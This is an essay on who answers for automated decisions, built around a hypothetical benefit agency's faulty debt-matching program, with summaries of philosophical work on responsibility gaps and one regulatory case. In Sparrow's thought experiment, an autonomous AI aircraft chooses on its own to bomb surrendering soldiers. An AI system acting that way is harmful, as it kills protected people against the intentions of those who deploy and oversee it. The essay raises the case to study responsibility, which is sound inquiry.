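# Human accountability for automated decisions

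## What it means to answer for an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a machine makes, or shapes so strongly that its output usually stands. Banks use automated decisions to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to award benefits and choose whom to investigate. The machine may follow a rule that somebody wrote or a pattern that a program found in past cases. Whoever is accountable for a decision must explain and justify it, face its consequences and put right any harm. An applicant turned down by a loan officer can ask the officer why, complain to a supervisor or go to a regulator, but when a program makes the decision, it may be unclear whom to ask. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued for about fifty years over how much that matters. The usual remedy is human oversight, which gives a person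 the task of reviewing, correcting or stopping the system, either case by case or by monitoring it as a whole.

### A million records, a thousand wrong notices

Suppose a government agency wants to recover benefits it overpaid. It runs a program that matches 1,000,000 benefit records against tax records and flags 20,000 people for debt notices. Of these, 19,000 owe money and 1,000 do not. The agency has ten reviewers, and each can check 100 files a day.

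The ten reviewers check 1,000 files a day between them, so they need twenty working days to look at every flagged person once. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer has a little under five minutes per file and sees, on average, 95 correct notices and five wrong ones. The agency wanted a program because the same ten people would take about four years to read all million records by hand. An official could truthfully say either that the program wrongly accuses one in a thousand of the people whose records it processes, or that it is wrong about one in twenty of the people it accuses.

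The agency can set this up in three ways. It can let the program decide alone and send notices before anyone opens a file. It can treat each flag as a recommendation and send nothing until a reviewer approves. Or it can let notices go out automatically while someone monitors the whole run, tracking the rate of successful appeals and checking samples, with the power to halt it. One day's sample of 1,000 files would turn up about 50 wrong notices, enough to show that the program has a problem, but this would not help the other 950 people sent wrong notices unless someone then stopped the run. If flags are treated as recommendations, a reviewer looks at every flagged person's file, though only briefly. If reviewers approve nearly everything, this becomes hard to tell apart from letting the program decide alone.

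In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, James Moor (1979), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. This distinction applies to all three arrangements. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. The matching program may be able to identify debtors, well or badly, but it can bill them only because someone at the agency gave it that power. Moor argued that whoever delegates the power to decide delegates control.

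### Six questions about one wrong notice

One of the thousand debt notices demands money from a woman who does not owe it, because the program merged her record with that of a stranger who shares her name and date of birth. The question of who is responsible for this has several meanings, and philosophers have not settled how many. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites two scholars, van de Poel and Davis, who each list nine senses of "responsibility", but their lists differ. Six senses are enough for this case.

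Nearly everyone involved helped cause the decision, including the programmer who wrote the matching rule, the manager who ordered the run, and the reviewer who approved the file. The program helped cause it too. Moor accepted that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but denied that they are legally or morally responsible, since "One cannot sue a computer."

Duties come with roles and exist before anything goes wrong. The reviewer had a duty to check the file, and the head of the agency had a duty to see that the agency billed only people who owed money. If nothing in the file looked odd, the reviewer may have done his duty and still let the notice through.

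Who deserves blame is a harder question, which the next part takes up. People easily confuse it with a fourth question, who has to explain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two by treating the duty to answer as the earlier step. Someone is answerable when it makes sense to ask that person for reasons. The person may then offer a justification, denying that the conduct was wrong, or an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but denying fault. Blame is possible only if neither holds up. So the head of the agency, who has never heard of this woman, can owe her an explanation without deserving any blame.

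An explanation also needs someone entitled to demand it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. From this definition, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, derive four questions to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the wrong notice, the forum might be the woman herself, an appeals tribunal, a public auditor or a journalist. Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable actor need not be the person who did the harm. Society may choose someone for their ability to pay, their position in a hierarchy or their ability to give an explanation. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on Bovens to warn that somebody has to arrange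 accountability, because it does not automatically stay with whichever human is left after automation.

The agency should refund whatever the woman has paid, and its contract may let it recover the cost from the software supplier. Neither payment requires anyone to have been at fault. Ordinary people also seem to separate payment from blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a survey by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

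The last question is who has to prevent the next mistaken notice. It may be a programmer the agency hired last week, who can correct the matching rule before the next run. She has a lot of work to do, but she doesn't owe an apology for this notice because she had nothing to do with it.

### When someone deserves blame

A person is usually blameworthy for a harm only if they meet two conditions, which the philosopher Trystan Goetze sets out in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. The control condition requires that the person controlled the actions that caused the harm. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that they were in a position to know what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions because it splits control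 into a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to have acted otherwise.

The reviewer had some control, since he could have rejected the file, but if the merged record looked like any other, he did not know it was wrong. The programmer controlled the rule but never saw the case. If a trial run had shown that one notice in twenty was false, however, the manager knew that about a thousand people would receive false demands. Not knowing which people does not seem to be much of an excuse.

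What counts as an excuse also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the case of a programmer who released a self-copying program, or "worm", on the early internet and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Such programs were new, and the computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent if nobody could have foreseen the result. Nobody would accept that defence today. Similarly, an agency that has run the matching program ten times could hardly plead surprise at the results, though it might have done so after the first run.

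Surveys of whom people blame cannot settle what it means to answer for a decision, because people can blame a thing that meets neither condition for doing so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes experiments in which participants attributed wrongness, blame and even guilty states of mind to machines. In one, based on publicised AI failures, describing a moral violation made participants judge the AI more harshly, but not the organisation, the programmers or the users behind it.

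Even when several people partly meet both conditions, it may be hard to say who was responsible for what. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands, according to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and found software errors, inadequate testing, poor interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person, because any one of these failures might not have been fatal without the others. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

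The debt notice has the same structure on a smaller scale. A clerk once left an identifying number off a form, the programmer allowed matches on name and birth date, the manager chose not to pay for a second check, and the reviewer had five minutes. If any one of these had been different, the woman might never have received the letter. In *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), published on IBM's website, the consultant Guy Pearce says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." A separate dispute is whether there are also cases in which nobody meets the conditions, leaving a "responsibility gap." When many people contribute to a decision, the blameworthy ones may be hard to find, or each may deserve only a little blame, but this doesn't show that nobody is to blame.

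### Owning a decision, and losing touch with it

A person who escapes blame for a decision can still respond to its results well or badly. Taking ownership means treating a decision and its results as one's own, including results one did not intend. Goetze compares this to a parent's responsibility when a child breaks something. We do not blame the parent as if the parent had done it, but we expect the parent to explain, apologise and clean up. Goetze thinks the people who build and deploy automated systems should take responsibility for them in the same way, and should replace a system whose decisions they cannot explain.

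To apologise is to acknowledge a wrong to the person harmed, accept it as one's own and commit to doing something about it. Empathy is understanding what another person is going through and being moved by it. Both can occur separately from ownership. A call-centre worker may feel deeply for the woman with the false debt but have no authority to cancel it. The agency may cancel it and print an apology in the letter without any employee having thought about her.

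Ethical detachment is a weakening of attention, concern or felt responsibility towards the people a decision affects, and distance can cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the designers of an automated system fix in advance how it will decide and rarely see what happens to the people it decides about, sometimes years later. But some distance is necessary for good work. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that surgeons could not cut into living flesh without psychological distance from the patient, but should still see the patient as a whole person. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he complained that many surgeons end up seeing everyone as an object. A reviewer who grieved over every file could not get through a hundred in a day, but his detachment becomes an ethical problem when he no longer registers that each file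 concerns a person.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum came to these questions through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that he was astounded when others hailed it as the beginning of automated therapy.

Weizenbaum raised his worry about responsibility before his well-known book. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described systems such as those that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built them over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. From then on, decisions rested on rules that nobody knew explicitly and nobody dared change much for fear of breaking the system. Policy makers could go on believing that they were in charge, but, he wrote, "No human is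 any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author and disagree. He could not do the same with the new systems because they had, in effect, no authors.

The claim in Weizenbaum's essay that responsibility had "evaporated" makes more sense if it means that people no longer accepted responsibility and no one could challenge the result. Taken literally, it conflicts with a later passage, where he insists that the computer scientist, like everyone else, is responsible for his actions and their consequences. People are still responsible but find this hard to accept because the authority to decide seems to rest with "distant and anonymous forces".

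Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) set no upper limit on how intelligent computers might become. It argued that the limits on their use were moral rather than technical, and that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." A computer might reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, saw nothing wrong with a machine that administered psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that such therapy would teach patients to regard themselves as objects, whatever else it did for them.

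Moor thought that Weizenbaum had not made his case. Weizenbaum never specified whether a "basis" meant the machine's inner workings or the reasons it could give, and it was at least conceivable that a computer would one day offer excellent legal reasons for a judgment. Moor thought people should find out by testing how competent computers are at a task. The two men were closer on responsibility. Moor held that people who hand over a decision have a continuing duty to ask how the machine's competence has been demonstrated and why it should decide instead of a person, and he expected economic pressure to weaken that duty.

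### The IBM page

A photograph of a typed page, supposedly from 1979 IBM training material, now circulates more widely than either man's work and expresses the worry much more briefly. The page states in capitals that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". Bonderud's article on IBM's website credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", without naming the manual. Goetze calls it a presentation slide.

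The evidence behind the date is thin. Book and Sword's *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023), a blog post, traces the image to a social media post of 17 February 2017. Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025) collects what others had found. The person who posted the photograph said that it came from internal training in 1979 and that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archives could not find the document after several searches, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

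Some details suggest the page is genuine. Contributors to Metabunk, a forum that checks doubtful claims, deciphered text showing through from other sheets. That text grants the computer whatever authority its social environment allows, limits its responsibility to performing as programmed, and lists its accountability as "none whatsoever". A list headed "some travesties" includes "computer as manager". One contributor thought the page was more likely a genuine handout than an elaborate hoax, which seems right. Even a genuine handout would not establish IBM policy, and nobody knows who wrote it or who read it. It shows at most that somebody teaching at IBM drew this conclusion.

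The conclusion also needs a premise that the page leaves out, that whoever makes a management decision must be the one who answers for it. Another Metabunk contributor rejected the conclusion on this ground, arguing that the person who delegated authority to the tool is "certainly accountable". Moor's distinction between power and ability supports the same reply. If that reply holds, the page gives a reason to make sure that somebody at the agency answers for the matching program, but no reason to keep the program out.

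### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum explained why so often nobody answers for an automated decision. Her essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, under which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. Accountability works when such people step forward to answer for what they did. Nissenbaum identified four barriers that stop them, and Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since restated what each barrier hides.

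Four barriers make it harder to hold people accountable for automated decisions. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm. The second is "bugs", because developers obscure fault when they describe errors as an unavoidable feature of software. The third is blaming the computer, which treats a machine as a moral agent and hides the people who could answer for the harm. The fourth is ownership without liability, where companies claim property rights in their programs but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage.

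All four could appear in a single reply to the woman with the false debt. The agency could tell her that several departments were involved, that there was a glitch, that the system generated the notice, and that the supplier's contract excludes any claim. All of this may be true. Nissenbaum accepted that people sometimes fail to step forward because they are puzzled about who is to blame, and sometimes because they are avoiding blame. One remedy she proposed was strict liability, which would make software producers pay for harm even when they had done nothing wrong. This could get the woman her money back without anyone untangling the causes, but it would not oblige anyone to tell her what had happened.

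## Whether some harms leave nobody responsible

Several people contributed to the woman's false debt notice, and an investigator could work out what each of them did and knew. Some philosophers think machines can also cause harms for which no investigation would find anyone to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva 2024) describes a gap as a case where leading theories of moral responsibility let us assign less responsibility for a harm than strong intuitions suggest somebody should bear. A philosopher can therefore remove a gap either by finding a responsible person whom others overlooked or by showing that the intuition is mistaken, and critics have tried both.

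### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which asks who is responsible for what learning machines do. Matthias starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

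Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour. Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Some machines go on learning while in use, so their behaviour depends partly on surroundings that nobody can predict or control.
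3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine have enough control over everything it does.
4. The machine itself is not responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias took it for granted that the machine is not responsible and spent most of the paper on the loss of control over it. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct every mistake. Training a neural network produces numerical weights that, he wrote, nobody can read directly, so people can find out what it will do only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, the machine may keep experimenting while in use, and its mistakes are part of how it improves. He imagined lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses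 a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer might prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait.

A programmer wrote the rule in the agency's matching program, and anyone who read it could see that two people might share a name and a birth date, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply. It would apply if the agency switched to a program that had learned to spot overpayments from old case files and kept adjusting itself after every appeal. Many systems fall between these two, learning during training and then running with fixed settings. Their makers may be unable to say why a system picked out a particular person, but they can measure how often it is wrong before releasing it.

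Matthias considered this kind of reply in a footnote and rejected it. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, he wrote, this does not rule out errors and so does not help with responsibility. He must therefore think that control requires foreseeing the particular error. That seems too demanding. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street doesn't know whom he will hit, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

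The argument also proves less than Matthias wanted. He defined responsibility as both having to explain oneself when asked and being a proper target for resentment or praise, and he treated moral responsibility and legal liability together. Lack of control is a good reason not to resent someone, but a much weaker reason to excuse the building's owner from explaining why he installed those lifts or from paying for the damage.

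Matthias thought there were already cases in which nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, we do not blame the technician, and society shares the cost. He worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common in situations where people expect somebody to be responsible. He thought giving up these machines was unrealistic, so morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

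### Sparrow's search for a defendant

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. He imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asked whom to put on trial.

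If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, those who sent it into battle accepted that risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. It is more natural to blame the commanding officer, since armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thought this would become unfair once a machine really chose its own targets, because the officer would be answering for decisions he did not control. He also argued that we can hold a machine morally responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires it to be able to suffer in a way that would move us.

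Sparrow compared fully autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He added a premise that Matthias's argument lacks, which is that war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. His reason was that the least we owe an enemy is that somebody answers for killing him. He concluded that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons, because doing so would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who took the blame.

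It is not obvious how much of this applies to a debt notice. Sparrow was writing about machines with something like beliefs and ends of their own, and he accepted that the weapons of his day were more like long-range artillery, as the debt program is. By his own reasoning, the manager who orders the run accepts the risk that some letters will reach the wrong people. A benefits agency could also decide to bill nobody, and that would not involve treating enemies like vermin, the wrong Sparrow wanted to rule out. His conclusion about weapons depends on what killing requires, so someone could accept it and still think that an automated letter needs only a quick way to cancel it.

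### The wish to punish

A court might find someone to pay the soldiers' families and still have nobody to punish. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* distinguishes these problems. A compensation gap arises when the law cannot identify anyone who must pay for a harm. Lawmakers can fill it fairly easily, for instance with an insurance fund. A retribution gap arises when people want to see a culpable wrongdoer punished and no such person exists.

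Danaher argues that people strongly want wrongdoers to be punished. In experiments, they pay out of their own pockets to punish those who break a group's rules. Work by Carlsmith and Darley suggests that when people set punishments, they care more about how blameworthy the offender was than about whether the punishment would deter anyone. Danaher then argues that robots will do more harm as they take on more tasks, but will lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will rarely have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent about it, and he thinks ordinary carelessness isn't enough to justify retribution. Large teams also build these robots, so even when some blame is due, each person's share may be far too small to match the harm.

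This gap is between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves. Danaher accepts that a strict believer in retribution would find nothing missing, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He worries that people who can't get the punishment they want may find a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that never seem to convict anyone. Manufacturers could also exploit the desire to punish by building robots that attract blame, since one experiment found that people held robots more responsible the more human they looked.

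*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, a 2020 reply, argues that we shouldn't trust the intuitions behind the wish to punish. That may be right, but people don't usually stop being angry when they learn where their anger comes from, and Danaher's practical worries only require that they are angry. Danaher also sees an opportunity for people who dislike retributive punishment, because if more harms have no culprit, the public may be more willing to listen to those who think the law should aim at reducing harm.

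### Four gaps in one notice

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of four gaps. The others concern explanation and prevention. None of the four requires a machine that learns, and a large bureaucracy with simple software can have all of them, so their account fits the original matching program better than Matthias's does.

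A culpability gap opens when somebody could have avoided a harm but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the woman's case, the reviewer, the programmer and the supplier might each offer one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that systems like this make such excuses more common, because the systems involve more people and are harder to predict. They worry that people who can regularly and legitimately avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

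The moral accountability gap concerns the explanations people owe one another in ordinary life, often without accusation. If the woman knows the reviewer, she might ask him why he approved her file. He can tell her that nothing looked wrong, but if the program is opaque, he can't tell her why it picked her, and he may not understand what his own approval contributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain to a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result. They think people who can't explain what they are taking part in gradually become less able to reflect on it.

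Public officials owe more formal explanations to tribunals, auditors and legislatures, and when they can't give them there is a public accountability gap. This can happen even if the program is simple. When caseworkers decided who owed money, a citizen could ask the caseworker. Automation moves much of the caseworkers' discretion to the people who turn the law into software and the people who prepare the data, and they often work for private contractors whom voters can't remove. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors for American welfare systems who couldn't or wouldn't say why their software had failed. The woman's record may also have passed through several agencies before the merge, and she might not be able to find out which one to ask.

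An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm, so it can be present before anyone receives a letter. The manager may sincerely believe that his job is to recover money and that false notices are a matter for the appeals office. Or he may know that he ought to test the program but lack the training, or the nerve, to delay a launch that his minister has already announced. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat these as different failures, and they need different remedies. Telling the manager about his duties would not help in the second case, because he already knows them.

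Dividing the problem this way shows why a single remedy is not enough. A program that can explain each match does not help the woman if the contractor keeps the explanation secret. Even if a law makes the agency pay, the manager may not learn to test the program. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole arrangement, including the people in it, for meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons. They also accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no culpability gap, only gaps in accountability and active responsibility. The wrong debt notice supports something close to this. It is hard to believe that nobody at the agency was to blame, but it is plausible that nobody could explain the notice or had thought it was their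 job to prevent it.

### Choosing to run a machine one cannot predict

Whoever puts an unpredictable machine to work usually knows that it is unpredictable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that philosophers have found responsibility gaps too easily because they look only at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road, but he is indirectly to blame because he could have decided not to get into the car. Someone who sabotages a car may likewise be to blame for a crash in which the driver did nothing wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a machine's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A machine without an operator still has enablers, and an engineer's negligence may explain what a self-driving car did years later.

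They make the same point in reply to the fear that companies will use their machines to avoid blame. Anyone who sets up a machine so that it will do wrong and nobody will be blamed is to blame for setting it up that way.

The choice to deploy matters even more when a system handles many cases. Suppose the agency's manager finds in a trial run that one notice in twenty is false, and suppose each notice has the same independent chance of being wrong. He can then be about 95 per cent sure that between 940 and 1,060 of the 20,000 notices will be false, and the chance that every notice is correct is effectively zero. Unlike Matthias's lift manufacturer, who faced one odd event, the manager is choosing a quantity of harm. The more people the program processes, the smaller the error in his estimate relative to the total. Errors with a shared cause would make the total harder to predict, and a program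 that goes on learning may drift away from its trial results, so he would have to keep measuring. If he never ran a trial, his ignorance is hardly an excuse, because he could have run one.

Knowing that harm will follow does not by itself make the manager blameworthy. He may have a justification, since officials who read files by hand also make mistakes and recovering public money is a legitimate aim. Matthias would have offered the justification that we can't do without such systems. That is plausible for some of Matthias's examples, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a rural district with no pathologist, but much less so for debt notices. The agency's reviewers could have looked at every flagged file in about a month, before any notices went out. They might have missed the merged record, but the manager would still need a good reason for not asking them to look.

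A related reply accepts that there will sometimes be nobody to blame but denies that this is a serious problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even when everybody has taken reasonable precautions. We accept this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as technology allows and consider the risk to each person as well as the total. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas nobody has settled what it involves for a system whose behaviour comes from data and many contributors. Their answer was fair in 2021 and is still partly fair, but it is an objection about missing standards, which regulators can write, and it gives no reason to think that blame will always be impossible.

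Peter Königs also holds that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps and that these need not be a problem. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Marc Champagne objects that this position makes no sense, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" must be troubled when both apply, just as there could not be calamities that bother nobody. Much of this seems to be a dispute about the word "gap". If it means only that a harm occurred and nobody deserves blame, then every blameless accident is a gap and Königs is right. If it means that blame is due but nobody is an appropriate target for it, Champagne is right, but somebody still has to show that such cases exist.

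An organisation may be responsible for a harm even when none of its members is. The philosopher David Copp imagines a corporate wrong for which every member has an excuse or a justification. He concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent that we can blame, and Philip Pettit reaches a similar view. This suits a public agency fairly well, since it has procedures for making decisions and can revise them, refund money and admit a mistake. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks caution that an organisation that responds only to considerations of self-interest may not qualify as a moral agent, and that our wish to blame something does not make it one. Danaher adds that fining a company rarely satisfies anyone. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people demanded that individual bankers suffer for what had happened. People may therefore still feel that nobody has answered for a harm, even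 when an organisation has.

### Missing control or too many people to ask

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to abandon the idea of a responsibility gap because they think it contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it. People can only have a reason to do what they can do, so it must be possible to assign the blame, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

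The argument is valid, but it depends on how a gap is defined. Da Silva defines it as a mismatch between theories and intuitions, which can exist without contradiction, and Matthias never claimed that blame was fitting in his cases. The argument does work against the reasoning that a human who did what the machine did would be guilty, so somebody must be guilty. Johannes Himmelreich, a sceptic about gaps, includes such a comparison with a human agent in his definition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and that we accept that nobody may be to blame for what a young child does.

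They propose replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it has no moral understanding. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes others to a risk that nobody should have to accept, while a sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not. A machine's enablers have a duty to close its control gaps by improving the machine, restricting where it works or supervising it. So if one false notice in twenty is too many, the matching program has a control gap on the day it starts, whether or not anyone ever identifies a culprit. This seems the most useful idea in the dispute for anyone running such a program, because the agency can act on it before sending any notices. But it doesn't specify how many false notices are too many, and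 it offers little to the woman who has already received one. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) keeps part of the older idea, replacing the responsibility gap with two narrower concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Maximilian Kiener thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. His *AI and Responsibility* (2024) defends what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model case is a lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck, which Bernard Williams used to discuss regret. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and what precautions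 he took, and perhaps an apology.

Kiener then considers machines with many contributors. An engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and it would not have crashed without both the software's mistake and the tyres. According to Kiener, Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because answerability does not shrink for each person as more people share it. A minor contributor may have a weaker duty to answer, and the victims may reasonably ask others first, but the duty does not disappear. Only people whose work made no difference escape it, such as the designer of a backup system that would have failed but was never used.

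On this view, the programmer, the manager and the reviewer all owe the woman an answer, and perhaps the clerk who left her number off a form does too. Many philosophers would disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment of his. Kiener describes his own argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. It is fairly convincing about the driver, who has only one family to answer to. But a reviewer who checks a hundred files a day would owe an answer to five wrongly billed people every day, on top of his other work, and could tell each of them almost nothing. Kiener recognizes that this abundance is hard to handle in practice. The agency could make it easier by naming one person who answers first and can find out the rest.

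None of this refutes Matthias's argument about blame. But if Kiener is right, that argument does not apply to the duty to explain, because a person can have that duty without having been able to predict the harm.

### Taking responsibility without having been at fault

People can also take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Goetze compares the people who build an automated system to a parent who answers for what a child broke, and calls the tie in both cases moral entanglement. This tie explains why it would be wrong for them to walk away from the harm, but it does not make them guilty.

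In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a military officer, could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon will do. This meets part of Sparrow's objection, since it is less unfair to punish an officer who agreed in advance. But agreement cannot make the officer deserve punishment, just as a man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his brother's crime.

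Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, makes a better distinction. He asks whether someone can become responsible for what a machine did simply by declaring that they are, much as a person can give permission by consenting. He defends a version in which the volunteer accepts a duty to answer, before or after the harm, but rejects one in which the volunteer accepts blame and punishment. Kiener (2025) develops the idea at book length. The head of the agency could take on this duty for the woman's notice by writing to her in his own name, explaining what had happened and telling her to come to him if it was not put right. He would then have new obligations to her, and she could fairly blame him if he did nothing beyond writing the letter.

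Strict liability, which Nissenbaum proposed for software producers, imposes a duty on people who have not volunteered for it. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the woman would have to show that the agency or its supplier could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is difficult if the program's behaviour surprised everyone. Under strict liability, she would have to show only that the program caused the harm. Danaher thinks that this rule, along with rules that make one party pay for another's acts, can fill most compensation gaps. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to prevent errors, because they pay for every one, including those that nobody could have foreseen. But a company pays the same whether it was careless or conscientious, so the fact that it paid doesn't show whether anyone did wrong.

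Danaher discusses a proposal to hold the managers of robot companies legally responsible in the way that military commanders answer for their troops. In the most famous precedent, an American military commission after the Second World War convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines. He was executed, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know what his troops were doing. Danaher argues that a strict rule will punish some managers who do not deserve it, while a relaxed one will leave some harms with nobody to blame. He also doubts that command responsibility would work when scattered groups of programmers build a system together and nobody is in command.

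British financial regulation applies a relaxed standard of responsibility to senior managers. Since 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a regulator can act against a manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this before the rule came into force, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

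Such rules have been used against a manager at the bank TSB. In 2018, the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the suppliers involved. This was real blame, since the regulator had to identify something he personally should have done, but it was for poor supervision and not for what happened to any particular customer. The manager of the debt program could deserve the same kind of blame for ordering the run without a trial, even if he had never heard of the woman.

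A written statement of responsibilities removes some excuses in advance, though it doesn't make anyone guilty. A manager whose statement covers the matching program can't say that testing it was somebody else's job, which also closes much of the active responsibility gap. Even if he tested the program, had reviewers check the doubtful matches and cancelled mistakes within a day, the woman might still receive a false notice. The agency would then owe her a refund and somebody would owe her an explanation, but nobody would deserve punishment. Her case would be like the technician's loss of the vehicle on Mars, an accident in which society bears the loss without looking for someone to blame.

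## The case that human oversight keeps people responsible

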